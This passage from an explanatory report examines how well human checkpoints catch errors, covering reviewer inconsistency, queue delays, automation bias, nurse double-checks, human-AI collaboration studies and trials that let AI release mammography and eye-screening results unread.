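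Becker and colleagues had more success with seeded targets. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. Fifty of the students got 50 extra displays scattered through the task, all containing a T. The other 52 got theirs in a single block halfway through, and only half of those displays contained a T. Both groups saw the right answer after each extra display. With either method, the students found more of the real targets than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms did not rise significantly. In further experiments, the extra displays mainly helped people find targets that resembled the planted ones. Airport security already plants images of weapons in X-rays of real bags to train and test its screeners. Planting errors at a checkpoint might also improve reviewers' detection as well as measure it, but only for the kinds of error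 that someone has thought to plant.

### Inconsistency

Fatigue and the rarity of errors can bias a whole group of reviewers in the same direction. Reviewers also differ from one another, and can differ more than their managers expect.

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this variation "noise" and describe a way to measure it. Underwriters at an insurance company each set a premium for the same realistic cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55% of the average of their two figures. A typical pair with an average of £10,000 might quote £7,250 and £12,750. For claims adjusters, who estimate the cost of claims, the median difference was 43%.

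A noise audit like this is useful because nobody has to know the right answer. But the underwriters worked from written files, whereas in their normal work they might have asked a colleague or client for more information. The audit also covered only one company, so it is weak evidence of how much underwriters elsewhere disagree.

It might seem that such differences cancel out, since the high quotes balance the low ones. They don't cancel for the people involved. If the right premium is £10,000, a customer who gets a quote of £13,000 may go elsewhere, and the insurer loses money on one who pays £7,000. The average is exactly right and both decisions are wrong. Kahneman and his co-authors express this with a standard formula from statistics:

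mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. In the example, bias is zero and noise is £3,000, so the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is also £3,000.

If software replaced the underwriters and always quoted £12,000 for this risk, it would have no noise and a bias of £2,000. Its typical error would be smaller than theirs, even though its average quote would be further from the right price. If it always quoted £14,000, it would be just as consistent, but its typical error would be £4,000, which is worse than the underwriters', and every customer with this kind of risk would pay too much. So consistency doesn't show that a system is accurate. A consistent error may be easier to find and correct once someone checks the results against the truth, but until then it can affect the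 same group of people every time.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested how consistently its reviewers decide which papers to accept. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (26%), and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each committee had picked a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 38%. The conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021, when the field was far larger, and found a similar level of disagreement (23%).

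The 2014 committees did agree on rejecting 101 papers, well over half of the total. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence found that among rejected papers, those with higher review scores later received more citations, but they found no such relationship among accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. If citations are a fair measure of quality, a checkpoint of this kind could be worth keeping to filter out clearly bad items, even if its choices among the rest are close to arbitrary.

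When two reviewers disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. For the 2014 committees, that minimum is 13% if each paper had a correct decision. The true error rate can be much higher, because reviewers who agree may both be wrong.

A low rate of disagreement can be misleading when errors are rare. In the English screening trial, the two readers disagreed about only 3.5% of women, but that was about 41,000 women, nearly four times the number in whom screening found cancer. The readers agreed so often mainly because most mammograms are plainly normal. In many centres, the second reader could also see the first reader's decision, which may have hidden some disagreement.

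Some of this inconsistency is useful, because a second reviewer can catch what the first missed only if the two sometimes disagree. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, two readers judged 99,013 mammograms without seeing each other's decisions. The first reader's recalls led to the detection of 616 cancers. The second reader recalled additional women, which led to the detection of 82 more cancers. Another 530 of those additional women turned out not to have cancer, or between six and seven for each extra cancer found.

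Managers can reduce noise without removing the reviewers by writing clearer criteria or averaging several independent judgements. Averaging four judgements halves the noise, but it takes four times as much labour and does not reduce any bias that all four reviewers share.

### Delay

A one-minute review can delay an item for days, because most of the delay may come before the reviewer opens the file. Working time is how long the reviewer spends on the item, and queueing time is how long the item waits for the reviewer. The two need to be measured separately, since a manager who records only working time will miss most of the harm from a slow checkpoint.

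The queue grows sharply as reviewers approach full capacity. In the simplest standard model, with one reviewer, random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average review time, where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy.

| Share of time busy | Average wait before a 10-minute review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
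| 90% | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes |

This also means that slightly faster reviews can shorten the wait considerably. If the reviewer who is busy 90% of the time cuts each review from ten minutes to nine, they are busy only 81% of the time and the average wait falls from 90 minutes to about 38. The model leaves out delays from nights, weekends and missing documents.

One of the most disputed queues is prior authorisation in American health insurance, which requires doctors to get an insurer's approval before some treatments. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and campaigns for less prior authorisation, surveyed 1,000 physicians in December 2024. They reported an average of 39 requests per physician each week, which took physicians and their staff 13 hours, or about 20 minutes per request. Ninety-three per cent said the process delayed care, and 29% said it had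 led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients.

These figures are a reason for concern, but they are a poor measure of harm. The doctors were recalling events in a process many of them dislike, and the survey had no comparison group. A doctor who remembered one serious event counted the same as one who remembered ten, so 29% of doctors could correspond to a very small share of requests. The survey also didn't separate the time a request waited for a person at the insurer from the time the doctor's office spent collecting documents.

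Official sources provide firmer evidence on wrongful refusals and waiting times. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had experts re-examine a sample of refusals by 15 large insurers that run private Medicare plans. They found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. These were false stops, and a patient who appealed would have had to wait again. Since January 2026, a federal rule has required these plans and several other types of insurer to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days. Private Medicare plans previously had 14 days for a standard request.

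The best evidence that waiting for a decision causes harm comes from American disability benefits. Applicants have to show that they cannot do substantial work, so most stay out of work until an examiner decides. Some examiners are much slower than others, and applicants are assigned to them more or less at random. In *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015) therefore compared similar people who had waited for different lengths of time, which gives much stronger evidence than a survey of people's impressions. An extra 2.1 months of waiting reduced applicants' later earnings by an average of $178 a year, or about 5%, and the effect lasted for years.

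Even a slow checkpoint may save more than it costs. *Rationing Medicine through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues, 2023) studied prior authorisation for drugs among low-income Medicare patients, whom the government had randomly assigned to insurance plans with different restrictions. Restrictions on a drug reduced its use by about 27%. They saved about $96 in drug spending per patient per year and added about $10 in paperwork costs. About half of the patients deterred from using a drug took a related one instead and the other half took nothing, so any harm to health has to be weighed against the financial saving. The saving also came partly from doctors and patients who never applied for authorisation, and who would not appear in a record of the insurer's decisions.

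### Applying the results to another checkpoint

The English and Norwegian studies covered the same task in similar programmes but reached different conclusions about whether detection falls during a session. Results are likely to differ more between mammograms and insurance claims or computer code. We therefore can't use evidence that radiologists miss 30% of rare cancers to estimate what share of errors a person who approves refunds will catch. But that evidence is a reason to test the person with errors that are as rare as the real ones.

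A team can measure its own reviewers much as these researchers did, using seeded errors and items it knows are correct. If two people independently review the same items, their disagreements show how consistent they are. Timestamps for when an item arrives, when a reviewer opens it and when they decide show how long the item waited and how long the review took.

The main difficulty is getting enough data. Reviewers at the hospital that Evans and colleagues studied missed 15 of 50 planted cancers, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 19% and 44%. With 500 planted cases and the same share of misses, the range would narrow to between 26% and 34%. But if planted errors are to make up no more than 1% of the items, 500 of them require a workflow of at least 50,000 items. A small team may have to accept a rough estimate, and should then check whether its decision would be the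 same at both ends of the range.

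## What happens when a person only watches or approves?

At many checkpoints, the reviewer watches a system that is already acting, or sees its answer and decides whether to accept it, rather than working through the case alone. People who are good at the original work can still be bad at these two jobs, even though both look easier.

### Passive monitoring

Passive monitoring means watching a system that rarely needs correction and having to step in when it does. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account, describes industrial plants where operators had to take over from automatic controls in abnormal conditions. Some designers thought operators were unreliable, so they automated as much as they could and left people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operators then had to notice when the automation failed and do its job themselves.

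Attention is the best-known problem. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's wartime research, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. That overstates the decline Mackworth measured, but his observers had signals to find in every session, whereas the operator of a reliable plant may wait weeks for one. Some plants made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

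Skill also fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner, and has to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. This problem was hard to see in the first automated plants because their monitors had once run the process by hand. An insurer could miss it for the same reason if the first people to review its software's decisions are the claims assessors who used to make them, since their performance would be little evidence of how well reviewers hired ten years later would do.

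The third problem is that a monitor who has to act suddenly hasn't had time to learn what the process is doing. Bainbridge described manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

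Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. In a performance case, keeping a competent monitor can become more expensive even as the monitor has fewer errors to catch.

Bainbridge argued mainly from industrial practice. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the large experimental literature and concluded that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. An example is a reviewer who answers emails between alerts. They found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone doesn't cure it.

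### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

The automated system in an experimental Uber vehicle detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the vehicle hit and killed her, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. The system tracked her until the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator, who had been driving for about 19 minutes, was looking down towards her phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's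 failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticises Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency, and says an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had also weakened the other protections. Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that the company had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which was incompatible with the self-driving system. Five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A second operator might have noticed the phone, but we can't tell from one crash whether the cut caused the death.

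The operator had the authority to brake and would have had time to do so if she had been watching. An uneventful drive would not have revealed her inattention. When a system makes no mistakes, an inattentive monitor has the same record as an attentive one, so a year without accidents is weak evidence that the monitor contributes anything. An interior camera recorded the operator looking away, but the recording could have helped only if someone had acted on it before the crash.

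### Automation bias and approval in name only

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. Parasuraman and Manzey distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. They found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

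One possible remedy is to show people fewer wrong answers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI system that withheld its less reliable diagnoses from clinicians. On cases where the AI was wrong, clinicians were right 53% of the time when they saw its answer and 62% when the system could withhold it. False positives fell from 44% to 21%, but clinicians missed about as many real cases (44% and 46%). Over the whole study, withholding answers increased false negatives. Clinicians may have taken a withheld answer as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be a new error of omission.

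An approval step can also leave no time for checking. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software at Cigna, an American health insurer, picked out claims to refuse and the company's doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At three minutes per claim, the work would have taken 15,000 hours instead of about 100. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment and did not deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment.

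Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so whatever accuracy the refusals had came from the software. The refusals could still have been right, since a simple rule can be right most of the time. A checkpoint like this has an added catch rate close to zero, so removing it would change few decisions. Keeping it would also do little to improve them, and patients would go on believing that a doctor had considered their claims. An insurer can't tell whether a doctor's review is worth having until it gives doctors enough time to do one.

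### Double-checking medicines

Two people can also approve each other's work without really checking it. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first nurse gives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something that may influence the second, such as "this is 5 millilitres of paracetamol".

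For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1%), a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

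These mandatory checks made no measurable difference to the error rate. Observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. But only 231 doses went without a full double-check, so the estimate is imprecise. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or about 133 hours a day across the hospital, at a cost of about A$2.7 million a year.

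For some lower-risk medicines, the policy let nurses decide whether to double-check, and the double-checked doses did have fewer errors (29 per 100 doses, compared with 37). Almost all of these checks were primed too, so priming can't fully explain why the mandatory ones seemed useless. Nurses may check more carefully when one of them has a particular doubt than when a rule requires the same check dozens of times a day. The doses they chose to check may also have differed from the others in ways that the adjustment missed.

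Westbrook and colleagues saw too few independent checks to judge whether they work. A randomised trial from 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, tested them with 82 nurses in simulated wards, using medicines with planted errors. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors. Pairs doing independent checks caught 77.7%, but took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

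If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, a pair would have caught about 89% of errors. In practice, adding a second nurse reduced missed errors by only about a third. Part of the shortfall came from social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort on a shared task. Nurses with under five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, and independent double-checking gave them no significant benefit. Among more experienced nurses, it raised the catch rate from 63.2% to 82.5%.

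The trial had 640 errors in 1,160 doses. Westbrook and colleagues rated only about 11% of the doses that required a double-check and received one as having errors with moderate or serious potential for harm. As with the mammogram tests, people probably catch a smaller share of errors in everyday work, where serious errors are rarer.

Some failures come from the relationship between the two people. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that pairs who double-checked noticed more planted errors than pairs who did not. But in some pairs, the first nurse raised a concern and the second wrongly reassured them. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step containing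 the error but did not recognise the mistake.

### Human and AI together, or either alone

If people overlook a system's mistakes and sometimes overrule its correct answers, the system may do better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A positive value means the combination did better.

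| Combination compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Humans alone, where they beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where it beat the humans | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Someone deciding whether to remove a checkpoint needs to know how people working with AI compare with AI alone. Where the AI performed better than people, adding a person made the results worse. Many studies instead compare people with and without AI, and people did better with it.

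Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. When it was classifying birds, the AI was still right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. In the hotel task, people improved greatly by following the AI but still overruled it too often.

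In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as they would at an approval step. But the results varied greatly between experiments, and average performance shows little about how serious the remaining errors were.

The experiments are also dated, since they were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and tested much weaker AI systems than those now in use. AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, more human checkpoints are making results worse. But the loss could now be larger or smaller, because newer systems make different mistakes and people may trust them more.

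Another weakness is that most participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment had 30 trials in a single session and never told people whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback. Their average result was slightly positive (g = 0.12), compared with −0.17 without feedback, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

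The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a clear loss when people got no feedback (−0.31) and a possible gain when they did (0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48). An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing until people have learned when to distrust it. Berger and colleagues call their results tentative because none of the experiments randomly assigned who received feedback. Still, many real checkpoints resemble the experiments without feedback, since a reviewer who approves an item often never hears whether it was wrong.

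### Counting the same evidence twice

Radiologists in a large experiment gave AI predictions too little weight, the opposite of automation bias, but still did worse with them on some cases. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and fell when the AI's estimate was uncertain.

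The explanation that best fitted the data was that the radiologists treated the AI's opinion as new evidence, although it came largely from the image they had already examined. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the AI has detected only the same shadow, its prediction adds no information and the right answer is still 50%. A radiologist who counts the prediction as independent evidence multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 80%.

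Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were independent. At a quarter of the weight, the radiologist in the example reaches about 59%, which is a smaller error but still a move away from the right answer. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would increase the error in this case, but would help when the AI had found something they had missed.

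*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a theoretical model of people who treat agreement with an AI as independent confirmation, and finds that this mistake does no harm when the person and the AI have no information in common. In the model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a weak AI can make someone who makes this mistake less accurate than they would be alone, and a sufficiently strong AI is more accurate alone than with that person. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI alone, so automation is more accurate in this model only because of a mistake in how people use the AI. Anyone arguing for automation on performance grounds should therefore check whether a different workflow could avoid that mistake before giving up what the person knows.

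In the radiology experiment, seeing patients' clinical histories, which the AI did not have, made radiologists more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement would assign most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, radiologists would take part in only about half the cases.

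### Repairing a checkpoint

The evidence for possible remedies to these failures is uneven. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's output. This gives a verdict the system can't have influenced, but it doesn't stop people from double-counting when they revise it. Thirty-five of the radiologists in the Agarwal experiment judged each case first without AI and then with it, and the researchers found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality.

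It may work better to leave both verdicts unchanged and combine them by a fixed rule, or to send disagreements to a third person, as some breast screening programmes do. Berger and colleagues note that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements have a good record. But a person has to do the full work on every item, which rules this out where the aim is to save labour. A less labour-intensive option is to change what the AI looks at. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI can make a better partner if it uses information the person hasn't seen.

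Planting errors for reviewers to find might also help. Extra targets helped in experiments by Becker and colleagues, but the participants were students searching for letters on a screen. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if its failure rate were artificially raised. In one study Bainbridge described, people made all the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their workload. Telling reviewers straight after each planted error that it was a test might reduce this distrust, since they would not blame the system for the error.

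Seeded errors could also make careful work more rewarding. Wharton Human AI Research's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to check a system costs more as it becomes more reliable. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of careful checking at £1 per item, and that effort raises the chance of catching an error by 50 percentage points. The bonus per catch needed to make the effort worthwhile is £200 if 1% of items are wrong, but £2,000 if only 0.1% are. In the second case, adding seeded errors to 1% of items and paying the same bonus for catching them would reduce the bonus needed to about £180.

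Reviewers could also make fewer but more important decisions. This idea is consistent with the optional double-checks in Sydney, where nurses chose what deserved a second look, and with the higher rejection rate for Claude Code's plans than for its single permission requests. Neither comparison was randomised. The selective prediction study was an experiment, and it shows that people who are shown less may miss more of the problems that the system doesn't mention.

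Reviewers who have almost no time, as at Cigna, need more of it, but more time isn't always enough. The mandatory double-checks took more than six minutes each and had no measurable benefit. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses skip checks. Fixing these problems would increase the number of completed checks, but nurses at the Sydney hospital already completed more than 90% of them. To find out whether a change has worked, a hospital needs to count the errors nurses catch rather than the checks they sign.

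A reviewer who spots an error needs the authority to stop it and the willingness to contradict a colleague or manager. The nurses who accepted false reassurance had the formal authority to stop but didn't use it. A rule that sends any unresolved doubt to a pharmacist might help in such cases, but it would need testing like any other fix.

Giving reviewers more time also reduces the savings that justified the automation. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) make this argument about police forces that use general-purpose AI, which is built on large language models and can attempt almost any written task. An officer can compare a risk score from a specialised tool with other information about the case. But when an AI summarises a case file, the officer can find its errors only if they already know the right analysis or work it out themselves.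 Relins and Birks conclude that police forces can get the promised time savings only to the extent that they relax human review.

Checking an answer can be much quicker than producing it. Suppose a police officer needs 60 minutes to read a file and write a summary, and an AI drafts one in a minute. Checking the draft's statements against the file might take 15 minutes, which saves 44. But that check would not reveal a witness whom the draft had left out. To find omissions, the officer might have to read the whole file, which could take 45 minutes and reduce the saving to 14. A force that plans on saving 44 minutes per summary therefore can't rely on its officers to find omissions.

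## What happened when clinics stopped having people read every result?

Some clinics let software release results that nobody has read. Medical screening provides the best evidence on removing this human check, because programmes handle huge numbers of similar images and missed disease often shows up later.

### Breast screening in Córdoba

Between March 2022 and January 2024, a screening unit in Córdoba, Spain, tested a workflow in which nobody looks at most mammograms. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), by Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues, reports the results of this trial, called AITIC. Software gave each of 31,301 women's examinations a risk score from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Two radiologists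 also read every examination without AI, so the trial compared both strategies on the same examinations.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the counts. The numbers of recalls below are calculated from its finding that about 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
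| Examinations read by a person | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Women recalled for more tests | about 1,500 (4.8%) | about 1,720 (5.5%) |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |

The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found 30 more cancers. It also recalled about 220 more women, roughly 190 of whom did not have cancer. It therefore saved about 180 readings for each extra recall and led to between six and seven false recalls for each extra cancer found. The second human reader in the study of 99,013 mammograms had a similar ratio of false recalls to extra cancers.

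The trial's non-inferiority margin was a 5% relative worsening, so the recall rate could rise from 4.8% to about 5.0% and still pass. It rose by 14.8% in relative terms (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The whole interval is above the margin, so the strategy failed this test. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* wrongly reports that it passed.

These totals combine two changes, because the AI strategy removed radiologists from low-risk examinations and helped them read the rest. The removal can't have produced the extra recalls or the extra cancers detected, since an examination that nobody reads never leads to a recall. Of the 252 cancers found by either strategy, 54 were found only under the AI strategy and 24 only under standard reading. Radiologists using the AI had read and cleared 13 of those 24 examinations, and the other 11 were among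 the 19,917 that nobody read. AI-assisted reading therefore found a net 41 more cancers, and removing the readers led to 11 being missed.

There were eleven cancers among the 19,917 unread examinations, or about 0.55 per 1,000. Among the examinations that radiologists still read, the rate was about 21 per 1,000, so the software sorted the women well.

A performance case should also cover a third workflow, in which radiologists use the AI on high-risk examinations and read the low-risk ones as before. On these figures, it would have found 239 cancers, 11 more than the AI strategy, but taken 39,834 more readings. That is about 3,600 readings for each extra cancer, compared with about 320 under standard double reading. At a minute per reading, roughly the pace in the English screening data, a radiologist would spend about 60 hours to find one more cancer. Many programmes short of radiologists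 could put those hours to better use.

The average combines two types of examination that had different results. Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, which build up a three-dimensional picture of the breast from several X-rays. The rate was about one per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations, compared with about 0.2 per 1,000 for ordinary digital mammograms. With so few cancers, this difference is uncertain, and the human readers may have overlooked more cancers on the ordinary mammograms. Recalls rose by 1.3 percentage points with ordinary mammograms but hardly changed with tomosynthesis.

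### Cancers that appear later

The rate of 0.55 per 1,000 covers only the cancers that standard reading found. A cancer that both strategies missed and that surfaced a year later would count equally against both, because the same woman went through both. The trial also can't show what would have happened to the 11 women in the unread group whose cancers standard reading caught. A clinic that had really stopped reading would have sent them home with a normal result. The paired design protected the women and made the comparison more precise, but it prevented any comparison of interval cancers.

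Interval cancers also help show whether extra detections are useful. The AI strategy found 10% more invasive cancers and 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some carcinomas in situ would never have harmed the patient, so finding more of them is not clearly a benefit.

The Swedish MASAI trial could compare interval cancers because it randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported screening or a control group. Gommers and colleagues analysed 105,915 women. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000) over two years of follow-up. The trial's 20% margin allowed a rate of up to about 2.1 per 1,000 in the AI group.

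ecancer calls this a 12% reduction, but the trial's wide confidence interval leaves open whether AI-assisted screening is better on this measure or somewhat worse.

Screening found 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed in the AI group and 73.8% of those in the control group. Part of that improvement comes from the larger number of cancers diagnosed in the AI group, 420 compared with 355, although random assignment should have made the groups about equally likely to have cancer. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the two years of follow-up, or never.

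MASAI used the same version of the software as AITIC and cut readings by 44%, but at least one radiologist read every examination. The trial supports dropping the second reader for low-risk mammograms, at least with fairly experienced radiologists and the one type of mammography machine it used. Gommers said that it does not support replacing health professionals with AI. AITIC supports the claim that radiologists would find very few cancers in the low-risk group. Neither trial shows how many interval cancers would follow if nobody read the mammograms in that group.

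By a rough calculation, the 11 cancers in Córdoba's unread examinations would have added 0.35 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened if all of them had surfaced before the next round. MASAI's margin, 20% of 1.76, is also about 0.35 per 1,000, so leaving those examinations unread could by itself have raised the interval cancer rate by the whole margin. Some of those cancers might have grown too slowly to surface in time, and better detection in the examinations that people still read might have made up for the rest. A randomised trial with an unread group could settle the question.

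### Scotland's automated eye grader

For about 15 years, Scotland has released eye-screening results without a person reading them. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if doctors don't treat it in time. Screening programmes regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes, and trained graders check the photographs for damage. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) dates Scotland's automated grader to 2011. The other UK programmes still rely on people alone.

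The software first checks that each photograph is clear and shows the right part of the eye. It then looks for small dark dots, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels or small bleeds. If all the photographs are usable and the software finds no dots, the patient gets a routine invitation to the next screening. Otherwise, a person grades the photographs.

Before Scotland adopted the software, Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2010) ran it on photographs of 33,535 patients whom graders in Glasgow and Fife had already assessed (*Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*). It would have released 12,185 of them, or 36.3%. The human graders had asked for a hospital referral, an early repeat or a further examination for 127 of those patients. Seven senior eye doctors reviewed these 127 cases and judged that the software was wrong to release 37 patients and right to release 63. They reached no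 consensus on the other 27.

The audit gives an error rate of 0.11% (37 of 33,535 patients), but most of those patients would still have had a human grader. Among the patients released without one, the rate was 0.3%, or 0.5% if all the cases without a consensus are also counted as errors. Anyone reading a performance case should check whether its error rate covers all patients or only those released.

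The errors were also less serious than you might expect from their number. The software flagged every patient with the most advanced form of retinopathy. Of the 37 patients it wrongly released, 31 had damage near the centre of the retina that called for a hospital referral. Fleming and colleagues cite another Scottish study in which only 13% of patients with such signs had laser treatment. At that rate, about four of the 31 would have had it.

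The software also released 1,286 patients with mild retinopathy, more than a tenth of all those it released. These were not errors in the workflow, because patients with mild retinopathy and patients with none all got another appointment in 12 months, though a test of disease detection would count them as misses.

An earlier study in Grampian had predicted that 45.7% of patients would need no human grader. Dirt and faulty sensors left marks resembling disease on the pictures from eight of the ten cameras, and Fleming and colleagues suspect that this is why the figure fell to 36.3%. Unlike the larger audit, the Grampian study also tested the human graders, who caught 327 of 330 patients with more than mild retinopathy. The software caught 323.

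### Eight systems in London

Software from different companies can perform very differently at this task. For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) invited 25 suppliers, and eight took part. The researchers ran all eight systems on images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London and compared the results with the final human grades. Four of the systems show how much the choice of software matters. "Referable" disease means damage that needs more than a routine repeat screening.

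| System | Referable disease caught | Visits that still need a human grader | Referable disease per 1,000 visits released |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 73.5% | 6 |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 48.5% | 4 |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 49.8% | 32 |
| MONA | 84.2% | 22.8% | 25 |

EyeArt and DRISTi would save about the same amount of work, but DRISTi would miss seven times as much referable disease. MONA would save the most work, but it falls just short of the 85% that the English programme requires of its human graders.

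Most of the missed cases were mild retinopathy with damage near the centre of the retina. All eight systems caught at least 95.8% of the most advanced disease, about the same share as the first human grader. Of the 18,887 visits by patients with referable disease and good eyesight, each system would have released between five and 24 that led to an urgent referral.

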